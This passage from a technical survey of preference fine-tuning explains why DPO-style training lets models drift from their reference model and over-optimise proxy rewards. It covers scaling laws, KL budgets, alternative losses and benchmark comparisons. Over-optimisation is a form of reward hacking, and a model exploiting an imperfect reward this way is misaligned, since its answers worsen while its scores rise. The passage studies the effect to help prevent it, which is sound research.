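If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent random noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, choosing answers with high proxy scores would partly select for noise. The gold score would then rise, on average, half as much as the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, on which its score and the gold score no longer agree. They link this kind of error to b.

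Their other experiments varied one condition at a time:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, whereas four times as many comparisons did.
- A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise the score reached at a given KL. It worked like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.
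- A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

A different formula, d × (a − b × d), fitted best-of-n sampling better. The researchers chose it using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. All of these results concern agreement with a gold reward model, and none measures how far that model's preferences differ from people's.

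### The same hump under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the tuned model to exploit, so it was not obvious that the same decline would occur. Rafailov and colleagues tested for it in the summarisation experiments whose KL values were described earlier. They used three sizes of Pythia model, seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), and trained on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

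With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. Runs with weak constraints on KL often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. This decline began before the models had seen any pair twice, whereas overfitting usually comes from seeing the same examples too often.

Over-optimisation also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model reached high KL, had low win rates and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion model was less prone to it, and with IPO showed little or none. In the reinforcement learning experiment, by contrast, models of two sizes peaked at the same KL, but both trained against the same reward model. In DPO, the tuned model also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger model means a larger reward model, and larger reward models tolerated more drift. That could explain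 the difference, although the Pythia experiments can't separate the effects of the model's two roles.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning law to their results, using win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The results therefore support the hump more strongly than the exact formula. With 256 posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the peak of any one run is uncertain. A smaller check with Gemma2-2B on HH-RLHF dialogues found similar humps for DPO and SLiC.

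Longer answers were only part of the problem. When the researchers added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell. They also found that answer length predicted the log-ratio between the tuned and reference models most accurately for the smallest model and for runs kept to low KL. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

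### Why the restraint weakens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer an explanation for why DPO does so little to stop the drift. When the margin is small, the DPO loss is approximately

loss ≈ 0.693 − margin / 2 + margin² / 8

The middle term rewards a wider margin, and the last term penalises it. If the current tuned model wrote both answers in each pair, the average gradient of the last term would point in the same direction as that of the reverse KL, so the loss would contain a true KL penalty. This can hold at the first step of offline training, because the tuned model and the reference model are identical. It stops holding once they differ, because the squared margin then measures changes only on old answers.

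Nguyen and colleagues used a toy problem with four possible answers to see how quickly the gradient of the squared term diverges from that of the true KL. With a large β, which keeps the tuned model close to its starting point, the two gradients were nearly parallel. As β became small, they soon diverged and could even point in opposing directions. The implicit penalty therefore works less well the further the model moves from its starting point.

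Reducing β does not always produce more drift. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports a test of four values of β on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with the learning rate held fixed. The final KL ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 nats per token and was highest at an intermediate β of 0.002.

In DPO, the model moves furthest at intermediate values of β because the size of each step is proportional to β × σ(−margin). When β is large, the margin grows quickly and σ(−margin) soon shrinks, so training slows after a small change in the log-probabilities. When β is tiny, every step is small because the step size is multiplied by β.

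### Better rankings, worse answers

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurately a model ranks answers and how good its own answers are. For DPO and SLiC, implicit-reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. Training loss did not predict win rate any better, so developers can't rely on either measure to detect over-optimisation without generating text.

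Chen and colleagues found that likelihood ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model were close to their starting values, then moved in opposite directions. They measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 500 prompts with the reference model's. The held-out loss was still falling when the win rate began to decline, so the usual rule of stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have produced a model whose win rate had already fallen from its peak.

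In a second experiment, they varied how strongly the reference model influenced training. With Δ again standing for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss was

loss = −log σ(β × (Δ_tuned − γ × Δ_ref))

Setting γ to 1 gives DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model. The reference model is usually wrong on pairs that are hard to correct, and γ multiplies its error. A smaller γ therefore makes it easier to rank those pairs correctly, but does less to keep the model close to its starting point. The researchers trained models with nine values of γ between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when γ was 1.25 or more. They also did so among models whose weights had stayed close to their starting values, but not among those that had moved further.

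Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability a model acquired in pretraining, but they did not test this. Their comparison covers only one dataset and one model. They measured distance in the weights, so the turning point can't be converted into nats.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also argue that the held-out loss tracks the quality of a model's answers only loosely, which makes it an unreliable guide to when to stop training.

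Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on newer models in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. Across all sizes, low validation loss correlated only weakly with good results, with rank correlations of 0.18 for chat benchmarks and 0.10 for benchmarks with fixed answers. On a scale from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst, the combination with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 for chat. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst of all.

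Losses at different values of β are not really comparable, because β is part of the loss. But when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β, the rank correlation between loss and overall results still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model and β.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO at its best setting scored 176 Elo points above the SFT model, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The worst setting scored 295 points below the best, or about 119 below the SFT model. These comparisons do not include KL, so they cannot separate the damage caused by drift from other effects of a poor learning rate.

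### Why the chosen answer's probability can fall while answers improve

Drift usually lowers the probability of the chosen answers, and at first this can happen while the model's answers improve, because the reference model has often learned to imitate all the chosen answers, including mediocre ones. The tuned model has to write those mediocre answers less often to do better than the average chosen answer.

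Suppose the reference model writes ten kinds of summary, each 10% of the time, and the chosen summaries have the same mix. Two kinds are much better than the rest. Training raises each of these to 40% and lowers the other eight to 2.5% each. The log-probability of the two good kinds rises by 1.39 nats and that of the other eight falls by 1.39 nats. Averaged over the chosen summaries, the change is

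0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 1.39 = −0.83 nats

The model now writes a good summary 80% of the time, up from 20%, even though the average chosen summary has become less than half as likely. The average would have fallen by the same amount if training had instead made the two worst kinds of summary more likely.

The average can therefore show how far the model has moved, but not whether it has moved in a good direction. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, summary quality again rose and then fell as the average declined. They conclude that some decline may even be needed for improvement. The loss function does not determine where the lost probability goes, so later changes may not be as useful as the early ones.

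Keeping the better answers likely does not prevent a model's own answers from getting worse. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), models that gave the better answers higher likelihoods did not consistently have higher win rates, and neither did models with larger gaps in likelihood between the better and worse answers. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps coincided with falling win rates after 1,000 training steps.

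### The turning point depends on the task

A model can also start getting worse at one task while it is still improving at another. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on varying numbers of pairs that contrasted a strong model with a weak one. Performance peaked at different numbers of pairs for different kinds of task, and fell with training beyond the peak.

In the Qwen3 runs at 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for benchmarks with fixed answers was five times the best one for chat, with β at 0.01 in both cases. Mahadik and colleagues also found that the best learning rate for chat generally fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Settings that stop training near one model's peak performance may therefore train another well past its peak.

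The checkpoint with the best answers is not always the best one to train further. For Olmo 3, controlling the length of answers in the preference data lowered benchmark scores after DPO but produced a better model after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning runs that started from the higher-scoring DPO checkpoint, which was trained without length control, tended to become unstable or get worse sooner.

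### How much drift can the data support?

More preference data should let a model move further before it starts exploiting errors. Gao and colleagues observed this but found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule and prove it for a simplified model of the problem.

In their model, there is a large pool of possible answers, and each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Any given answer suits a prompt with probability p. The training data contains M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. A starting model picks among the suitable answers without regard to reward. A tuned model can use the comparisons, but its KL from the starting model may not exceed K nats. Its average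 gain in reward is then at most

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The gain depends on the smaller of the allowed KL divergence and the logarithm of the amount of data. The proof treats the two limits separately.

The KL limit comes from a standard inequality. For any function f, the average of f under the tuned model is at most K plus the log of the average of e^f under the starting model. Let f be t times an answer's reward above the mean, where t is any positive number. Because the starting model ignores rewards, the reward of its answer is normally distributed, and the log of the average of e^f is at most t²s²/2. This gives

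t × gain ≤ K + t²s² / 2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K) / s gives the tightest limit, a gain of at most s√(2K). This explains why early gains in reinforcement learning grow roughly as the square root of KL.

The data limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contains no information about answers outside the comparisons, so picking one of them brings no expected gain. Even a model tuned on the exact reward of every compared answer could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows like s√(2 log N), which leads to the second part of the formula.

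Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. Instead of spreading the comparisons over many answers, one can take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks about 775 answers. The tuned model draws a random group of about e^K suitable answers from these and picks the highest ranked, which costs no more than K nats. For large K and M, the gain is close to

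s × √(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M))))

When p is near 1, the logarithm here is about half the one in the upper limit, so the two gains differ by a factor of about √2 when data is the constraint. Random label errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model do not change the form of the result.

In the simplest case, every answer suits the prompt and p is 1. The data then supports about log M nats of useful drift, ignoring the constants inside the logarithm. The table also includes a case where only one answer in a hundred suits the prompt.

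| Comparisons | Useful drift, p = 1 | Largest gain, p = 1 | Useful drift, p = 0.01 | Largest gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.0 nats | 4.0 s | 3.4 nats | 2.6 s |
| 30,000 | 10.3 nats | 4.5 s | 5.7 nats | 3.4 s |
| 300,000 | 12.6 nats | 5.0 s | 8.0 nats | 4.0 s |
| 3,000,000 | 14.9 nats | 5.5 s | 10.3 nats | 4.5 s |

Each tenfold increase in data adds only 2.3 nats to the budget, so going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the largest possible gain by about 9% in the simplest case. These budgets are approximate. Restoring the constant raises the upper limit for 300,000 comparisons to 13.3 nats, while the construction with 775 ranked answers makes full use of only about 6.7 nats.

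### Testing the data law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from users of a chatbot comparison site, giving 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, trying many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

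They then fitted a curve of the form a + b × f(M) to the peak rewards of ten proxies in each setting, each trained on a different amount of data. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the share of variation explained was:

| f(M) | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to the amount of data or its square root. They are much less conclusive about whether growth follows the square root of the logarithm or the plain logarithm. With error-free labels, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, but not for the smallest. When random errors changed a third of the labels, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The practical difference is small: if both curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the next tenfold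 increase adds 30% of the gain between those points under the square root of the logarithm and 37% under the plain logarithm.

The results were almost the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives each sampled answer a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. This weighting approximates the ideal result of RLHF without training a language model.

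The experiment supports the shape of the data law more than the limit it predicts in nats. The fits left a and b free, so they did not test the constants in the theory. Best-of-8,192 also reaches only about 8 nats, so the experiment could not show what happens at the predicted limit of 12.6 nats for the largest dataset. The theory gives a ceiling on the gain but does not predict how fast answers get worse when a model drifts past the limit. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from relying on an imperfect proxy, since a method that used the data perfectly would stop gaining but not get worse.

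Aouad and colleagues optimised against explicit reward models and did not test DPO, which is the most important limitation for preference fine-tuning. They leave language-model training and human labels to future work. The ceiling in their theorem applies to any way of using the comparisons, but a real training run may use much of its KL on changes that don't improve quality. At the 0.83 nats per token in the HelpSteer3 test, a 200-token answer has a total KL of 166 nats, more than ten times what even 3 million comparisons could make useful in the simplest case.

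If a similar limit applies to DPO, it would help explain why some of the summarisation runs peaked so early. After a quarter of the 92,000 pairs, the log of the number of comparisons is already 10.0, and the remaining three-quarters raise it only to 11.4. KL, however, kept rising throughout the pass.

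## Which changes to the training loss limit drift, and what do they cost?

Two ways to limit KL are to stop training early and to change the loss so that a longer run does less damage. Filtering out similar pairs and HyPO's correction for a wrong reference model, both described earlier, deal with particular pairs, but most of the losses below change how training treats every pair.

Nearly all of them depend on the tuned model only through the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that such a loss, whatever its formula, moves the parameters in one step by

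learning rate × (d_w × g_w − d_l × g_l)

As before, g_w and g_l are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The weight d_w sets how strongly the loss pushes the chosen answer up, and d_l sets how strongly it pushes the rejected answer down. A new loss can change only these two weights, which DPO keeps equal.

When the two gradients partly align, a step neither lowers the chosen answer nor raises the rejected one if

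(g_w · g_l) / (g_w · g_w) ≤ d_w / d_l ≤ (g_l · g_l) / (g_w · g_l)

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both answers lose probability below it and gain probability above it. The band runs from 2 to 2.5 in the earlier example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The table gives the effect of one step with different weights, in units of the step size.

| Push on chosen | Push on rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
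|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (DPO) | −1.00 | −3.00 | +2.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −2.75 | +1.85 |
| 1 | 0.45 | +0.10 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| 6 | 1 | +4.00 | +7.00 | −3.00 |

Only the third row is inside the band, and its gap widens less than a fifth as fast as DPO's. This is a hard case because the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, which makes the band narrow. The band is wider when the gradients differ more.

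### Holding up the chosen answer

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer. Writing r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) − α × log π(y_w | x)

so the model keeps imitating the chosen answers while it learns to prefer them. The constant α is hard to set. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the push on the chosen answer starts at 1.05 and the push on the rejected one at 0.05. The second fades as the margin grows, and the first never drops below 1. Cho and colleagues found that the loss behaves much like DPO when α is 0.1 or less, and that at 10 it drives the model far from the reference model. Even the run with a large KL described earlier used an α of only 1. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the added term barely changed likelihood ranking accuracy and raised the length-controlled win rate by about two points.

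A developer can also restrict the SFT loss to the closest pairs, as Pang and colleagues did. Their full method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the clearer pairs. With Llama-3-8B, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% when SFT covered roughly the closest tenth of the pairs. When SFT covered half of them, the win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

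DPO-Positive applies its correction only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − λ × max(0, −r_w))

In the worked example, where the chosen answer has lost 4 nats, its implicit reward is −0.4, the margin is +0.4 and the DPO loss is 0.513. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty of 0.4λ from the margin. If λ is 1, the penalty cancels the margin and the loss returns to its starting value of 0.693. If λ is 5, the margin after the penalty is −1.6 and the loss is 1.78, which is higher than before training.

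While the penalty applies, the push on the chosen answer is 1 + λ times the push on the rejected one. With λ = 5, both answers gain probability and the gap between them narrows, as the last row of the table shows. Once the chosen answer is back at its reference probability, the loss is ordinary DPO again. The chosen answer should therefore stay near its starting probability, as it did for one prompt in a toy task that Cho and colleagues ran. In the same task, some answers outside the data still gained probability under DPO-Positive. With a real model, Qwen 0.5B, DPO-Positive kept KL low.

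### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number f slightly below 1:

loss = −log σ(r_w − f × r_l)

This small change matters because standard DPO, where f = 1, has the same loss when both answers become less likely by the same number of nats. With f at 0.95 and β at 0.1, a joint fall of 100 nats lowers the total inside the brackets by 0.5, and training then has to make up the difference. With f above 1, a joint fall raises the total, so the model can keep reducing its loss by making both answers less likely. Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama-3-8B, and the model soon wrote unreadable text.

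Bounded DPO (BDPO), the method of Cho and colleagues, limits how much the rejected answer can contribute. Let t_l be the rejected answer's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model. Then

loss = −log σ(r_w − β × log(λ × t_l + 1 − λ))

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, pushing the rejected answer all the way to zero adds only 0.069 to the margin. Any further progress has to come from the chosen answer. The worked example would have a loss of 0.87, so BDPO also treats it as worse than no training at all.

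Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss never rises during training, the chosen answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability. For λ = 0.5, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69 nats. The proof covers a dataset with one pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, and the bound then no longer holds for that pair. The bound also doesn't limit how far the chosen answer's probability can rise. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the model always gives the chosen answer, which would take it far from the reference model. In the Qwen run, however, KL stayed low under BDPO too.

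Cho and colleagues then compared the methods on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models.

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9% |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0% |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0% |

BDPO came first in every column, but by small margins. IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, and the researchers ran each setting once.

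Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, argue that pushing down a rejected answer does most harm once it is already very unlikely. Their loss, Gate-DPO, weakens the push only then:

loss = −log σ(r_w − g × r_l), where g = σ(50 × (s − τ))

In one version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities and τ is 0.10. The gate g is close to 1 when s is 0.2, one half when s is 0.10, and about 0.08 when s is 0.05. Another version sets s to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and τ to 0.005, so g cannot fall below 0.44.

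Whether the first version would have helped in the worked example depends on the length of the rejected answer. At 100 tokens, a log-probability of −58 means an average token probability of 0.56, so the gate stays open and the loss is the same as DPO's. At 20 tokens, the average is 0.055, g is about 0.10 and the loss is 0.87. The log-probability of a long answer can therefore fall by many nats without triggering the gate.

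Mouiche and Bahi tested the gate on four models, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, and two datasets. With the gate, the chosen answers gained probability in all eight combinations. Ordinary DPO had caused little drift in some of these, such as LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, where the chosen answers lost only 0.06 nats. In others, the gate replaced a downward drift with an upward one. For Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, a loss of 7.3 nats became a gain of 11.8, which makes a chosen answer about 136,000 times as likely as before training. Judges preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, at rates from 52% to 69%, but on only 30 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about 9 points.

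### Does holding up the chosen answer shrink the margin?

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about this trade-off. They compare one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same model. Apart from a positive factor, the chosen answer's log-probability ends up higher by

(1 − f) × (g_w · g_l)

and the gap between the two answers ends up narrower by

(1 − f) × (g_l · g_l − g_w · g_l)

Their version of the second result is about a smoothed form of implicit-reward accuracy, which moves in the same direction as the gap. The formulas use the same overall weight on the pair for both losses, but the two weights are exactly equal only at the first step, when both margins are zero.

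A trade-off exists only if both expressions are positive, and this depends on the data. For a Llama-3-8B SFT model on UltraFeedback test pairs, Yang and colleagues found that g_w · g_l was positive in 71.4% of pairs, and that weakening the push on the rejected answer reduced the margin in 81.7%. (An appendix gives the second figure the opposite sign, but the average they report is clearly negative.) The remaining 18.3% of pairs must all have a positive g_w · g_l, because it has to exceed the squared length of g_l. We can therefore sort the pairs into three groups:

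| Share of pairs | Effect of f < 1 on the chosen answer | Effect of f < 1 on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | Higher | Smaller |
| 18% | Higher | Larger |
| 29% | Lower | Smaller |

The trade-off holds on average, but for only about half of the individual pairs. For more than a quarter of pairs, weakening the push makes both measures worse. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing f separately for each pair, but leave this to future work.

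In full training runs, implicit-reward accuracy on held-out pairs rose steadily as f increased from 0.5 to 0.95. When f was 0.99, the chosen answers were visibly more likely than under DPO, while accuracy and the margin were almost the same as under DPO.

The benefit to the model's answers is much harder to find. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o graded.

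| f | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

With a fixed f, Llama scored higher than it did under DPO at some values of f, but Qwen did not at any. At f = 0.95, neither model scored higher than under DPO, but the perplexity of held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, in nats.) The difference is 1.45 nats per token, or almost 300 nats over a 200-token answer. Yang and colleagues also report that a judge preferred DPO-Shift's answers when f was close to 1. They asked the judge which answer was closer in meaning to the dataset's reference answer, so the test partly measured imitation.

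### Why the KL penalty fails when nearly everyone agrees

None of these changes addresses the size of DPO's target margin. Under perfect training, the log-ratio shifts by (1/β) × log(α / (1 − α)) nats, as derived earlier, where α is the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 divides this shift by ten, but for any β it still grows without limit as α approaches 1. The strength of the KL penalty, β, therefore affects the final result only where people disagree.

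Most datasets record a single verdict for each pair, which the loss treats as perfect agreement. No finite margin then minimises the loss, which keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero. In practice, the shrinking gradient weight σ(−margin), the end of training and conflicting labels on similar pairs limit how large the margin gets.

IPO replaces this open-ended goal with a target:

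loss = (Δ_tuned − Δ_ref − 1/(2τ))²

where Δ is again the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If the gap has widened by more than 1/(2τ) nats, the gradient narrows it again. When a pair appears with labels in both directions, the loss is lowest at a shift of (2α − 1)/(2τ) nats. With β and τ both at 0.1, the two methods aim for these shifts:

| Agreement | DPO | IPO |
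|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 nats | 0.1 nats |
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 99.99% | 92 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 nats |

IPO leaves a reference error of more than 5 nats uncorrected, as explained earlier in the discussion of ranking errors. It also limits only the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability. Like DPO, it pushes equally on both answers, so both can fall together. If the chosen answer has lost 20 nats and the rejected answer has lost 25, the loss is zero.

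### Replacing the KL penalty

A different group of methods starts from the RLHF objective and swaps the KL penalty for another measure of distance. Let t be the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). Many such measures have the form

sum over y of π_ref(y | x) × f(t)

where f is now a function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL. Repeating DPO's derivation with another f gives

loss = −log σ(β × f′(t_w) − β × f′(t_l))

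where f′ is the slope of f. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* works out which functions allow this. For well-behaved f, the requirement is that the slope goes to minus infinity as t goes to zero. The best model then gives every answer some probability, and the derivation never has to deal with an answer at exactly zero. Earlier work had also required f to be convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, but the proof shows that this is unnecessary.

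The paper also shows why the penalty in DPO does so little to limit drift. The derivation gives exactly the same loss whether the RLHF objective penalises changes in all answers or only in those that appear in the dataset. Training is therefore the same under both objectives, even though the second lets unseen answers change freely.

Under the second objective, probability can move to an unseen answer at no charge. If some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as the two in the pair, which is likely among so many possibilities, the best model satisfies

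π(y | x) ≤ c × π_ref(y | x)

for both answers in the pair, where c ≤ 1 is the value of t at which f is lowest. For KL, c is 1/e, or 0.37, so both answers lose at least one nat. The paper's condition for preventing displacement follows directly: f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. The proof establishes that the condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), from Huang and colleagues, adds a chi-squared term to the KL term because the chi-squared term alone does not have an infinite slope at zero. SquaredPO, introduced in the nonconvex paper, uses half the squared logarithm, the same function as Schulman's k2 estimator. The last two columns show how far an answer's log-probability falls under the second objective with β at 0.1. In one column, the best unseen answer has the same reward, and in the other its reward is higher by 1.

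| Method | f(t) | Minimum at | Fall, equal reward | Fall, reward lower by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | t log t | 0.37 | 1.0 nats | 11.0 nats |
| χPO | ½(t − 1)² + t log t | 0.57 | 0.6 nats | 10.0 nats |
| SquaredPO | ½(log t)² | 1 | 0 | 1.7 nats |

The slope of χPO's function is t + log t. For an answer that has become less likely, this is almost the same as DPO's log t, so χPO hardly changes the loss in the worked example. The two differ when an answer becomes more likely. Making it 50 times as likely raises its implicit reward by 53β under χPO, compared with 3.9β under DPO. A small rise in probability is therefore enough to reach a large margin, and training then stops widening it. χPO thus limits the large ratios that make coverage poor, but does little to stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely.

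SquaredPO's slope is (log t) / t, which instead limits how far an answer's probability falls. With β at 0.01 and the chosen answer's probability fixed, the rejected answer must lose 300 nats to reach a margin of 3 under DPO, but only 4.3 nats under SquaredPO. However, (log t) / t peaks when an answer is e times as likely as it was at the start of training, and then declines. Beyond that point, the loss pushes a chosen answer down and a rejected one up.

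To test the methods, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts with β set to 0.01. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 512 posts with those of the starting model.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but models trained with it never wrote clearly better summaries than the starting model. At the same β, SquaredPO lets the model move much less from its starting point than DPO does, so it may have avoided the decline mainly because the model changed little. Comparing it with DPO at a higher β would test this. After one pass, the three methods were within half a point of one another on AlpacaEval 2.

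The chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. The biggest difference was in how often the decline continued. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. For a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

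### Rebalancing every step

Chen, Wu and colleagues keep the loss and adjust its two weights directly. Their reward calibration rescales the pushes so that

d_w / d_l = length of g_l / length of g_w

which is the middle of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale. For the gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), the ratio becomes 2.24. One step then raises the chosen answer by 0.16 and lowers the rejected one by 0.35, so the gap widens by 0.51 instead of DPO's 2.00. Estimating the lengths from the model's last layer keeps the extra cost small, and a run on Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

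Calibration usually brought training into the band, but its effect on test scores varied greatly. The averages below cover six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, calibrated | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.4 | 36.3 | 43.7 | 45.1 |

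The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral is measured against a failed baseline, which scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. Oddly, the same model scored 37.6% on GSM8K, as high as the models that had trained successfully. Calibration made almost no difference where the original run had gone well.

DIL-BCE, the loss in the last row, avoids a shared margin altogether. It applies one term to each answer:

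loss = −log σ(log t_w) − log σ(−log t_l)

The push on the chosen answer fades once that answer has become more likely, and the push on the rejected one fades once it has become less likely. This loss generally stayed inside the band without calibration. DDRO, another loss with separate terms, sometimes left the band, so separating the terms does not guarantee staying inside it. Chen, Wu and colleagues also accept that preserving the chosen answer is not always best.

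### Comparisons across methods

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF with several of these losses and measured the changes from the SFT model in nats. Cal-DPO pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed value, +½ for the chosen answer and −½ for the rejected one.

| Training | Widening of the gap | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
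| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, average probability | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

The methods that kept up the chosen answer's probability produced a gap between chosen and rejected answers roughly 40% smaller than DPO's, but unrelated answers lost far less probability. Under DPO, much of the probability those answers lost went to outputs the model already favoured, whose log-probability rose by 5.9 nats. DPO-Shift hardly differed from DPO here, although Yang and colleagues found that it had a large effect on perplexity. IPO and Cal-DPO prevented most of the damage with simpler formulas than Gate-DPO's.

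Pang and colleagues compared answer quality more independently. They used GPT-4.1 to score models that the SimPO researchers had trained on UltraFeedback and released. They were not entirely neutral, because their own MixDPO is also in the table. CPO combines an SFT term with a DPO loss that has no reference model. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests.

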